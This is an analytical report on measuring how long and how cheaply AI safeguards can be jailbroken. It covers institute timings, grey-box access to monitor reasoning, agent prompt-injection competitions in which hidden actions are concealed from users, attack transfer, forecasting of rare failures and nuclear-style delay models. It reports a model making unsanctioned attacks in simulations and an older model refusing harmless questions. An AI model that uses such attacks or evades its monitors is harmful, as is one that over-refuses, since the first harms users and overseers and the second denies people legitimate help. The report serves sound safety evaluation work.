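The gap between domains is better evidence. If a model lasts five hours against one kind of request and ten minutes against another, its intelligence can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both tests. Differences in investment can explain it, though the scarcity of innocent uses may explain part of it. The institute adds that a more capable model may be easier to attack if its monitor has not also improved.

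### Tests since the Trends Report

The institute intended to publish its Frontier AI Trends Report regularly, but its blog had announced no second edition by late October 2026. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had evaluated more than 30 models by the time of the first edition and had shared most of its earlier findings only with government and AI companies. The public times are therefore a small part of its work.

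Davies names two of the tested systems, OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. He says the institute found attacks on them, reported the attacks and helped to fix them, but he doesn't say which of his jailbreak times are for these two systems.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives the fullest public account of a test on a named model. The institute tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI improved them in response to its reports. In every round the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks that the model does largely by itself, such as finding weaknesses in software and developing ways to exploit them. They also appeared not to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive cyber skills. OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and worked on fixes before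 launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

For these tests, the institute had what OpenAI calls "grey box" access, which gave its specialists information an ordinary attacker would not have. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

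In the table, a dash marks a gap.

| Model | Domain | Time to a universal jailbreak | Outcome | Testers' access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes | Public attack, 98% compliance | Through the developer |
| Later of the two, six months on | Biological | Over 7 hours | New attack, 89% compliance | Through the developer |
| Recent model, first provider | Biological | 30 minutes | Defeated | Through the developer |
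| Recent model, second provider | Biological | 5 hours | Defeated | Through the developer |
| One model tested in two domains | Biological | 5 hours | Defeated | Through the developer |
| The same model | Other harms | 10 minutes | Defeated | Through the developer |
| Open-weight model | – | 20 minutes | Defeated | Weights |
| Well-defended closed model | – | 5 hours | Defeated | Through the developer |
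| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | – | – | Attacks found and reported | – |
| GPT-5, 2025 | – | – | Attacks found and reported | – |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours | Defeated in every round | Grey box |

The entry for GPT-5.5 records only that the institute tested the model's cyber safeguards, a test that has its own heading in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*. Some of the institute's other recent work on leading models covers questions other than how long safeguards hold. In September 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, which is a finding about the model's own conduct. The institute's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured cyber capability.

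For GPT-5.6, the amount of activity blocked and the time needed for a jailbreak give very different impressions of the same safeguards. OpenAI says that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. That is a large change for ordinary users, some of whom will now have harmless requests blocked, but specialists still often needed only hours to get past the safeguards completely.

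Newer figures from other testers use units other than hours. In November 2026 the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, put the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Success rates like these don't show how many hours an attacker would need.

### How far a single timing can mislead

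The institute usually publishes one time for each model and domain. Some people find a jailbreak quickly by luck, so two equally strong safeguards can produce quite different times. Suppose that a team finds jailbreaks at the same constant rate on both. If T₁ and T₂ are the times to the first jailbreak of each, the probability that the second time is at least k times the first is

P(T₂ ≥ k × T₁) = 1/(k + 1).

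The chance of a gap at least that large in either direction is twice this. Two safeguards of equal strength would show at least a tenfold gap, like the one between providers, about 18% of the time. They would show at least a fifteenfold gap, like the one between open and closed models, about 12% of the time, and at least a thirtyfold gap, like the one between domains, about 6% of the time.

Seven hours is 42 times as long as ten minutes. A gap that large would appear by luck in slightly under 5% of such comparisons, so the later system was probably harder to defeat, but how much harder is almost unknown. Under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two average times runs from about 1.1 to about 1,600. The seven-hour result alone is compatible with an average anywhere from 2 to 280 hours.

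These intervals may be too wide. An experienced team's times probably vary less than a constant rate implies when the team follows a familiar routine. The institute also knows which companies have added safeguards and what they added, which gives it other reasons to believe the differences are real. But it chose these pairs as examples, and the most striking gap among many tests tends to exaggerate the typical one. The institute could reduce both problems by having several specialists attack each model separately and publishing all their times.

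### What the clock leaves out

The ten minutes and the seven hours aren't fully comparable, because on the earlier system the specialist had a known attack to try and it worked. If the developer had already blocked that attack, the same specialist might have needed several hours, even with the rest of the safeguard unchanged. Some of the fortyfold gain may therefore come from blocking one well-known attack. That is still worth doing, because public attacks are the kind most people can use.

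A repeat of the test might take ten minutes again if the new attack on the later system became public before the developer blocked it. If the developer blocked it first, the next attacker would have to find another attack, and the original test didn't measure how long that would take.

The seven hours also exclude preparation. Davies describes the search for new attacks as his team's everyday work, and by the end of 2025 the team had been doing it for two years. A newcomer would first have to learn much of what the team had learned in that time.

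The team's growing experience also makes times from different years hard to compare. Davies says that every time defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. If the specialists became twice as fast in the six months between the two tests, seven hours of their later work would equal 14 hours at their earlier speed. The improvement against an attacker who had learned nothing in the meantime would then be 84-fold instead of 42-fold. Specialists broke GPT-5.6 within hours in 2026, but this doesn't show that safeguards stopped improving after 2025, because the safeguards and the attackers may both have improved. The 2026 test also covered a different domain, and grey-box access probably saved the specialists time.

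The earlier figures also depend on which version of a model the AI Security Institute could access. It sometimes tests a model before release, or with safeguards that differ from those on the public version. The time recorded in such a test might be shorter or longer than the time needed to jailbreak the product customers use, and the published figures don't show which tests this affects.

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. The advantage of time is that it is easy to understand. If a model's safeguards lasted ten minutes, its developer can't plausibly claim that they would stop a determined expert.

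### A novice, a skilled group and an attacker with automated help

The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but it publishes no times for novices. They could take ten times as long or a thousand times as long, and some would never succeed because they wouldn't know where to start. A novice is more likely to copy an attack than to invent one, so it matters more whether any public method currently works. Testing known methods is a better way to find that out than timing specialists.

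FAR.AI's leaderboard, described earlier, is such a test. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the organisation ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random assembly alone produced 63 universal attacks on Grok and 18 on Gemini. For the two models that withstood the testing, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI puts the cost above $14,200.

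That last figure is uncertain. If the unsuccessful search cost $14,200, then by the rule of three the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak with these methods could still be as low as about $4,700. More importantly, the figure applies only to known methods. Before the GPT-5.6 models were released, the institute's specialists had often needed only hours to defeat their safeguards. OpenAI had worked on the attacks they reported by the time of the search, which may explain some of the difference. But the institute expects similar attacks to remain, which suggests that the specialists' originality and privileged access explain much of it.

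People as capable as the institute's specialists, with the same tools and access, should expect to need on the order of seven hours, or one working day, though a single measurement leaves large uncertainty. Most groups would need longer because they couldn't see the classifiers' decisions, might lose accounts to bans, and would have to build their own tools. The outsiders who defeated Anthropic's classifiers, a different set of safeguards, typically reported spending tens of hours. But even 100 hours would be a small part of a weapons project that takes months, so a safeguard of this strength would delay a competent and patient group without stopping it. Detection during those hours might still stop the group, but the institute's published times don't include an estimate of that chance.

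Once someone has built an automated tool like the institute's own Boundary Point Jailbreaking, each further jailbreak takes computing power and many queries but little of a person's time. An estimate in specialist hours would therefore greatly overstate the difficulty for anyone who has the tool, though not for those who would first have to build it.

However, computing power doesn't always replace expertise. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, a type of chip used for AI, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under this jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. With the initial safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0%. After further work by OpenAI it was zero, but that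 result covers only this one attack, which OpenAI had already studied. Human specialists, helped by their grey-box access, found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. A total of machine hours depends on the search method, so it needs as much explanation as a total of human hours.

Attackers can also choose an easier target. If the best-defended model withstands attack for seven hours, that matters little when another company's model is about as capable and lasts 30 minutes. Open-weight models further limit the value of strong safeguards, because they eventually match what closed models can do. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute still sees value in defending the most capable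 models well, because this gives governments and companies time to prepare before the same capabilities become cheap and widely available. On its latest figures for cyberattacks, they would have about half a year.

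## Competitions and retests that let the attacker try harder

The AI Security Institute's times come from a small team of specialists. Testers can also recruit many more attackers, let them reuse attacks that have already worked, or let them repeat the same request thousands of times. Any of these can make the same safeguard look much weaker.

### The agent challenge of 2025

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and the institute ran what was then the largest public red-teaming competition. The targets were agents, language models that can use tools to do things such as send messages or make purchases. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 simulated scenarios. In each, participants had to make the agent break a rule, such as the rule against showing one patient's medical records to another. They could talk to the agent directly or use indirect prompt injection,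 planting instructions in material the agent would read while it worked, such as a web page. The organisers hid the names of the 22 models the agents ran on. An automated judge decided what counted as a success, and the institute's staff reviewed appeals.

In a competition whose results Gray Swan (2025) published, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break AI models, and more than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. Participants broke every model in every scenario, even though more than nine in ten attempts on each model failed.

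The average attempt is a poor guide because it mixes beginners with experts. Five participants tied for first place with 924 different successes each, which is exactly 21 models times 44 scenarios, so they had probably beaten every combination that counted. The top ten participants together had at least 8,955 successes, about 14% of the total. Almost none of the safeguards held against attackers this skilled who had a month to try and a prize to win.

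The researchers then tested how well an attacker could do by reusing other people's best attacks. They chose up to five strong attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in all, and ran them against 19 models. A single query made a model break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten queries were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models. The 19 included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition, so none of the attacks had been written for them.

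Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. One template, in which the attacker only had to fill in the request, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

Indirect attacks succeeded far more often than direct ones, with average rates of 27.1% and 5.7%. The overall average in this breakdown is 12.7%, which can't be successes divided by attempts, so the contrast between the two kinds of attack is more informative than either rate alone. Direct attacks are closer to the misuse that most safeguards in the earlier cases were meant to stop, because in an indirect attack the user is usually the victim and the attacker is a third party.

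### The competition on hidden instructions

A later competition focused on indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a particular harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the final message to the user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

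Here, too, the success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios broken give different impressions. About 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, or about a third. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker can practise on an open-weight model in private, without risking a ban. These results suggest that such practice helps little against the most robust model, and that attacks developed against that model often work on the others. But 44 attacks are a small sample, and the contest gave entrants no particular reason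 to develop attacks on one model for use on another.

The researchers call their success rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to guess. However, the bound accounts for attackers' knowledge but not their skill. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. A group with that ability would have produced a much higher average.

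Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, which suggests that participants had not run out of ideas. But the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so reworded versions of one good attack would produce the same steady growth.

After the 2025 challenge, Gray Swan gave the sponsoring laboratories the full set of attacks. After the later one, it gave laboratories the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, and gave the British and American government institutes all the attacks. It released only 95 attacks to the public, which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Sharing attacks helps developers repair weaknesses, but it also makes those attacks less useful as a test, because a model trained on last year's attacks will do better against them even if a new attacker would find it no harder to beat. Gray Swan therefore writes new scenarios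 for each round. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a later bounty for attacks on agents as customers use them.

### Whether more capable models are harder to attack

Neither competition found that generally more capable models were much harder to attack successfully. In the later one, the correlation between a model's score on a test of graduate-level science and its attack success rate was −0.31. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.7 to +0.3, so the data are consistent with anything from a strong protective effect to a slight harmful one.

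Comparisons between individual models are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, however, robustness rose with capability, from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more to its robustness than its capability does, which agrees with the institute's view that safeguards improve mainly when developers invest in them.

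*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attackers defeated most of the published, purpose-built defences it retested. Expertise can also help attackers. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, for some models, attackers who could learn from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as those who combined known tricks at random.

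### Success over repeated attempts

An attacker without expertise can still keep trying. How much this helps depends on how the chance of success varies between requests, which a single success rate does not measure.

Suppose that a test sends many harmful requests once each and 1% succeed. If every request has the same 1% chance on every try, then someone who repeats a request 100 times will succeed with probability

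1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

But the same test result could occur if 1% of requests always succeed and the other 99% never do. The attacker would then still succeed on only 1% of requests after 100 tries at each. The table also includes a case between these two.

| How the 1% average arises | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
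| One request in ten has a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One request in a hundred always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes. If tries are independent, any other distribution with an average of 1% gives results between them. Bans and limits on the number of requests provide much of the protection when every request has a small chance of success, because the attacker needs dozens of tries. But if a few requests always succeed, the developer needs to find and block them, because a ban after ten refusals comes too late.

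More tries also give the judge more chances to mistake a failed attack for a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the probability of at least one false success in K tries as 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ, where f is the judge's false positive rate and errors are independent. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes would report at least one success in 100 tries 63% of the time, even if the safeguard never failed.

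To tell the rows of the table apart, testers have to repeat each request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn such repetitions into a forecast. They assume that the chances of success across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If A(n) is the share of requests that have succeeded at least once after n tries, then for a larger number of tries N they predict

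A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α.

The exponent α, estimated from the data, describes how many requests have a chance of success close to zero on any one try. A lower α means there are more of these requests. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 84% when α is 0.4, but only 68% when α is 0.1.

Feng and colleagues tried this on 159 harmful requests with three automated attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true chance, had an average error of 12.04 points. It underestimates the risk because it counts a request that failed 100 times as having no chance of success, although a request with a 1% chance per try will fail all 100 tries about 37% of the time.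 The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another at a single try but had overtaken it by 15 tries.

These good results come from two fairly weak models, on which at least 72% of the requests eventually succeeded. The beta distribution may fit other cases less well. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied a version of the method to another attack and found two separate groups of requests, some that succeeded on almost every try and many that rarely did. A single beta curve couldn't fit both groups. The researchers also had to allow for requests with no chance of success, because many had never succeeded in 100 tries. Allowing for such requests is the hardest part of the problem for well-defended models. A request that can never succeed and one that succeeds once in 1,000 tries usually look the same after 100 failures,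 but they differ greatly for an attacker who can make 10,000 tries. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly attributes the errors of earlier forecasting methods to approximations that fail with few samples.

Attackers can also vary the attack instead of repeating it. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting the share of requests on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds. If two variants each succeed on 30% of requests but never on the same ones, this share is 60%.

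Automated attacks that refine a prompt step by step often succeed early or not at all. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one such method succeeded 477 times against Claude Fable 5, 247 of them at the first step. This result is closer to the lower rows of the table than to the top one, and it suggests that an attacker would gain relatively little by persisting with that method.

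### Forecasts from the tail of a small test

A developer who tests a few thousand requests before release may serve billions afterwards. The requests that produce harmful output may be so rare that the test contains none of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the danger by looking at the test requests that came closest to producing such output.

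They begin by measuring each query's elicitation probability p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a refusal may still have a p of 1 in 10,000. Measuring p therefore gives more information than recording each failed query as a failure, because some were much closer to success than others.

They then convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

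which spreads out the very small values. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory describes how the highest values in a large sample behave, and shows that for many kinds of data they settle into one of three patterns. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern. Under it, if S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

a straight line with a negative slope a. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they find the point on the line where the share is 1/n, which gives

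ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast for the most dangerous of the n queries.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the top 1% of test queries have a p of at least 10⁻⁴ and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 10⁻³. That tenfold step into the tail shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that the line continues, so each further tenfold step also shrinks the exponent by a quarter, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. If the best query in a test of 1,000 had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the method would therefore predict that the best of 100,000 queries would work about 2% of the time.

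The researchers also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the user sends each of them once,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The chance that at least one query succeeds can be high even if no single query works reliably. If each of 100,000 independent queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

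### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these and compared the forecasts with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they predicted the risk at 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. For the most dangerous query, 72% of forecasts across their various settings were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

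A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by far more. The average error for the most dangerous query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

To save computation, most of these tests also used the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a stand-in for harm, although a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. There, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the most dangerous query would work more than half the time.

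The method assumes that the queries after release come from the same source as those in the test and differ only in number. The straight line describes how lucky someone will get by drawing more queries from that fixed pool. An adaptive attacker violates the assumption by reading each answer, working out why the query failed and changing the next one, and may reach in 50 tries a query that the pool would not have produced in a billion. The difference can be large. In the competition on hidden instructions, the average attempt succeeded at most 8.5% of the time on any model, but attacks that had already beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded at least 44% of the time on every other model. A fit to the tail of the ordinary attempts on those other models would not have accounted for the work that went into beating Opus.

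Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their attackers as non-adaptive. Their method is better suited to accidents and casual misuse, because millions of ordinary users don't coordinate and their past requests are fairly good predictors of future ones. It could also help a developer monitor a deployed model, since a steady rise in the highest elicitation probability would give some warning before the first failure.

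### Later work on rare failures

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each query and uses these estimates to predict the worst case among untested queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The forecasts were reliable when the researchers used 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the other 70%. This was much easier than the task developers face, because the untested set was little more than twice the size of the tested one.

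The choice of prompts remains a serious difficulty. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and found that the estimates changed substantially with the assumed distribution of prompts. A model therefore has no single failure probability independent of the prompts it receives.

Researchers also need to decide what counts as a good forecast. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of one in a billion has a tiny absolute error but could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains models so that forecasts of their rare failures become more accurate.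 Both approaches still depend on the assumption about adaptive attackers. Extrapolating from a curve of red-team effort, as some safety cases do, faces the same objection if real attackers learn in ways that the red team did not.

### Red teams weaker than the model they test

The attacker's ability also affects the result, and it may matter more as models improve. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied this with language models as the attackers, because a model's ability is easier to measure than a person's. They removed the refusal training from 22 open-weight models and had them attack 29 targets, testing more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker used up to four automated methods that imitate human red-teamers and had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests.

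The researchers measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. More capable models were better attackers, and for most targets the success rate fell steeply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. To describe this, the researchers convert each score into log-odds, logit(s) = log(s/(1 − s)), and define the capability gap as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

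The success rate then follows an S-shaped curve,

logit(success rate) = kδ + b.

For the typical target, k was 1.73 and b was −0.79. An attacker as capable as such a target would succeed on about 31% of requests. At a capability gap of −2, the rate would be about 1.4%.

To forecast how well human red-teamers will do, Panfilov and colleagues assume that a person has a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. On the typical curve, that person would succeed on 64% of requests against a model that scores 80%, 11% against one that scores 95%, and about 2% against one that scores 98%. They conclude that human red-teaming will become less effective as models surpass people, and that developers will need capable automated attackers.

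At a gap of −2, a red team with 50 requests would fail on all of them about half the time, even against typical safeguards. That failure would reflect the red team's weakness, so the test could not distinguish typical safeguards from excellent ones. Criminals could also surpass the red team by using stronger open-weight models released after the test, so Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to retest existing systems after each such release.

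There are good reasons to doubt how far the curve applies to people. A multiple-choice test is a crude measure of the ability to deceive a model, and the attackers' success correlated more closely with the social-science parts of the test than with the scientific and technical parts. People also learn from one target to the next, whereas these automated attackers started afresh with each request. The institute's specialists still defeated GPT-5.6 in every round in 2026, which is evidence against the idea that human experts are becoming less useful, although the specialists had privileged access.

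The study also appears to contradict the competitions, which found only a weak link between capability and robustness. This may be partly because Panfilov and colleagues included targets as small as one billion parameters, while the competitions used leading models of more similar ability, and a relation is harder to detect over a narrow range. The competitors could also adapt more freely than the automated attackers. Even in the study's data, safeguards can matter more than capability. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their modest scores predicted, probably because Meta had given them unusually strict safety training. Llama 2 was also known for refusing harmless questions.

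### How cheaply a test can prove weakness

A red team can show that a weak safeguard is weak without great skill or much time. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model. The model blocked every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. FAR.AI then tried three attacks that needed no machine learning expertise. Their success rates were between 98% and 100% in every domain, and the model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

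The attacks took an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The 15-minute attack had the highest success rate, 100%. Somebody had already published it on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. DeepSeek could block it on its own service, but not in copies that people have already downloaded.

FAR.AI needed only 15 minutes and a search of social media to show that the safeguards were weak, whereas even 300 failed attempts would not have ruled out a 1% success rate, by the rule of three. Struppek and colleagues don't state how many requests they used, so the difference between success rates of 98% and 100% may mean little. Their conclusion that low-skilled attackers can defeat these safeguards would hold even if the true rate were half as high.

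## How nuclear sites estimate delay and detection without attack data

The red teams in the earlier cases could attack the whole safeguard, often thousands of times. A nuclear site can't allow repeated break-in attempts until one succeeds, and may never have had a real attack to learn from. Engineers therefore divide an imagined attack into steps, estimate or test each step separately, and calculate a result for the whole attack. Much of the method comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre that has worked on it since the 1970s.

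The calculation treats an attack as a race between intruders and guards. Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, point out that the guards respond only after an alarm. A barrier that delays an undetected intruder for an hour therefore gives the guards no extra time. A site needs to detect intruders early and then delay them long enough for the guards to arrive.

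Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from a training course, defines an interruption as the guards arriving before the attackers finish, in large enough numbers to make the attackers stop and fight. The effectiveness of the site's protection is the probability of interruption multiplied by the probability that the guards then win. The method described here gives only the probability of interruption. Sites estimate the guards' chance of winning in other ways, including mock attacks.

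### From a floor plan to a list of paths

The analyst begins by listing the ways in. Another International Training Course chapter, *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, represents a site as nested areas, from the land outside to the enclosure around the target. The analyst lists every gate, fence, door and wall that an intruder could go through between one area and the next. The chapter's sample facility has six boundaries between areas, with two, three, three, two, two and one ways through, which makes 72 routes to the target. A thief also has to get out, so there are 72², or 5,184, combinations of entry and exit routes. Attackers may use force, stealth or deceit at each barrier, which multiplies the possibilities further.

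For each step on a route, the analyst enters the probability of detection and the time the step would take. Both depend on the attackers' tools and skill. The analyst takes these from the design basis threat, which is the official description of the attackers the site must be able to defeat.

The simplest version of the calculation can be done by hand. The analyst starts at the target and works backwards along the attackers' route, adding up the times of the steps until the total exceeds the time the guards need to respond. This gives the critical detection point, the last place where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time. The probability of interruption is the probability that at least one sensor up to and including that point detects the attackers. If the sensors fail independently, the analyst multiplies their chances of missing the attackers and subtracts the product from one.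 The site's score is the lowest result for any route.

### The EASI formula

The pencil-and-paper version assumes that everyone takes exactly the expected time. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) introduced the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, a method that allows for variation in these times and was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) sets out the mathematics.

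An alarm helps only if somebody also gets the message to the guards. If P(D) is the probability that a sensor detects the intruders and P(C) the probability that the message gets through, the probability of a useful alarm is

P(A) = P(D) × P(C).

The guards must then arrive before the attackers finish. EASI treats both the attackers' remaining time and the guards' response time as normally distributed, which means that each follows a bell curve around its average. If the two times are independent, the difference between them also follows a bell curve. Its mean μ is the average remaining time minus the average response time, and its variance σ² is the sum of the two variances. The probability that the guards arrive in time after an alarm is the probability that this difference is positive,

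P(R|A) = Φ(μ/σ) ≈ exp(1.7μ/σ) / (1 + exp(1.7μ/σ)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The expression on the right is an approximation that a calculator of the 1970s could work out quickly.

Finally, EASI considers each detection point in turn as the place where the first useful alarm occurs, and adds up the results:

P(I) = Σᵢ P(Aᵢ) × P(R|Aᵢ) × (1 − P(A₁)) × … × (1 − P(Aᵢ₋₁)).

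Each term is the probability that no earlier point raises a useful alarm, point i does, and the guards then arrive in time.

Bennett and Sasser give the example of a saboteur who has to get past a camera with a 30% chance of detection and then two door sensors with a 97% chance each. The probability of interruption is only 0.35, because detection at the doors often comes too late. On average, the saboteur needs 3.6 minutes to get from the first door to the target, and the guards need four to respond. Replacing the camera with one that detects 80% of intruders raises the probability to 0.75. Keeping the old camera and halving the guards' response time raises it to 0.91.

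### A worked example

Suppose a site has three detection points on its weakest route, with detection probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Messages reach the guards 95% of the time. From the three points, attackers need an average of 300, 210 and 60 more seconds to finish, and the guards need an average of 180 seconds to arrive. Each of these times has a standard deviation of 30% of its mean. Ozkutuk and Chirayath's *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design* attributes that ratio to tests of response times at Sandia.

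At the first point, μ is 300 − 180 = 120 seconds and σ is √(90² + 54²), or about 105 seconds. The ratio of μ to σ is 1.14, and 87% of the bell curve lies below that value. The same calculation applies to the other two points.

| Detection point | Chance that the first useful alarm occurs here | Chance that guards then arrive in time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.475 | 0.874 | 0.415 |
| Second | 0.399 | 0.641 | 0.256 |
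| Third | 0.108 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

The products add up to a probability of interruption of about 0.67. The best of the three sensors contributes almost nothing, because it detects the attackers two minutes too late.

Suppose that 150 of those seconds are a guess at the delay from one barrier between the second and third points. If the barrier takes only 75 seconds to get through, the remaining times are 225, 135 and 60 seconds, and the probability of interruption falls to 0.43. The time left after the first alarm has fallen by only a quarter, but the probability of interruption has fallen by more than a third.

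| Change to the example | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| The 150-second barrier takes 75 seconds | 0.43 |
| The first sensor detects 80% of intruders instead of 50% | 0.78 |
| The last sensor detects all intruders instead of 90% | 0.67 |
| Guards need 120 seconds instead of 180 | 0.82 |

This kind of comparison may be the method's most valuable product. An analyst who doesn't trust the 0.67 can still conclude that money spent on the last sensor would be wasted, because that holds for almost any plausible set of delays. The table also shows which guess most needs testing.

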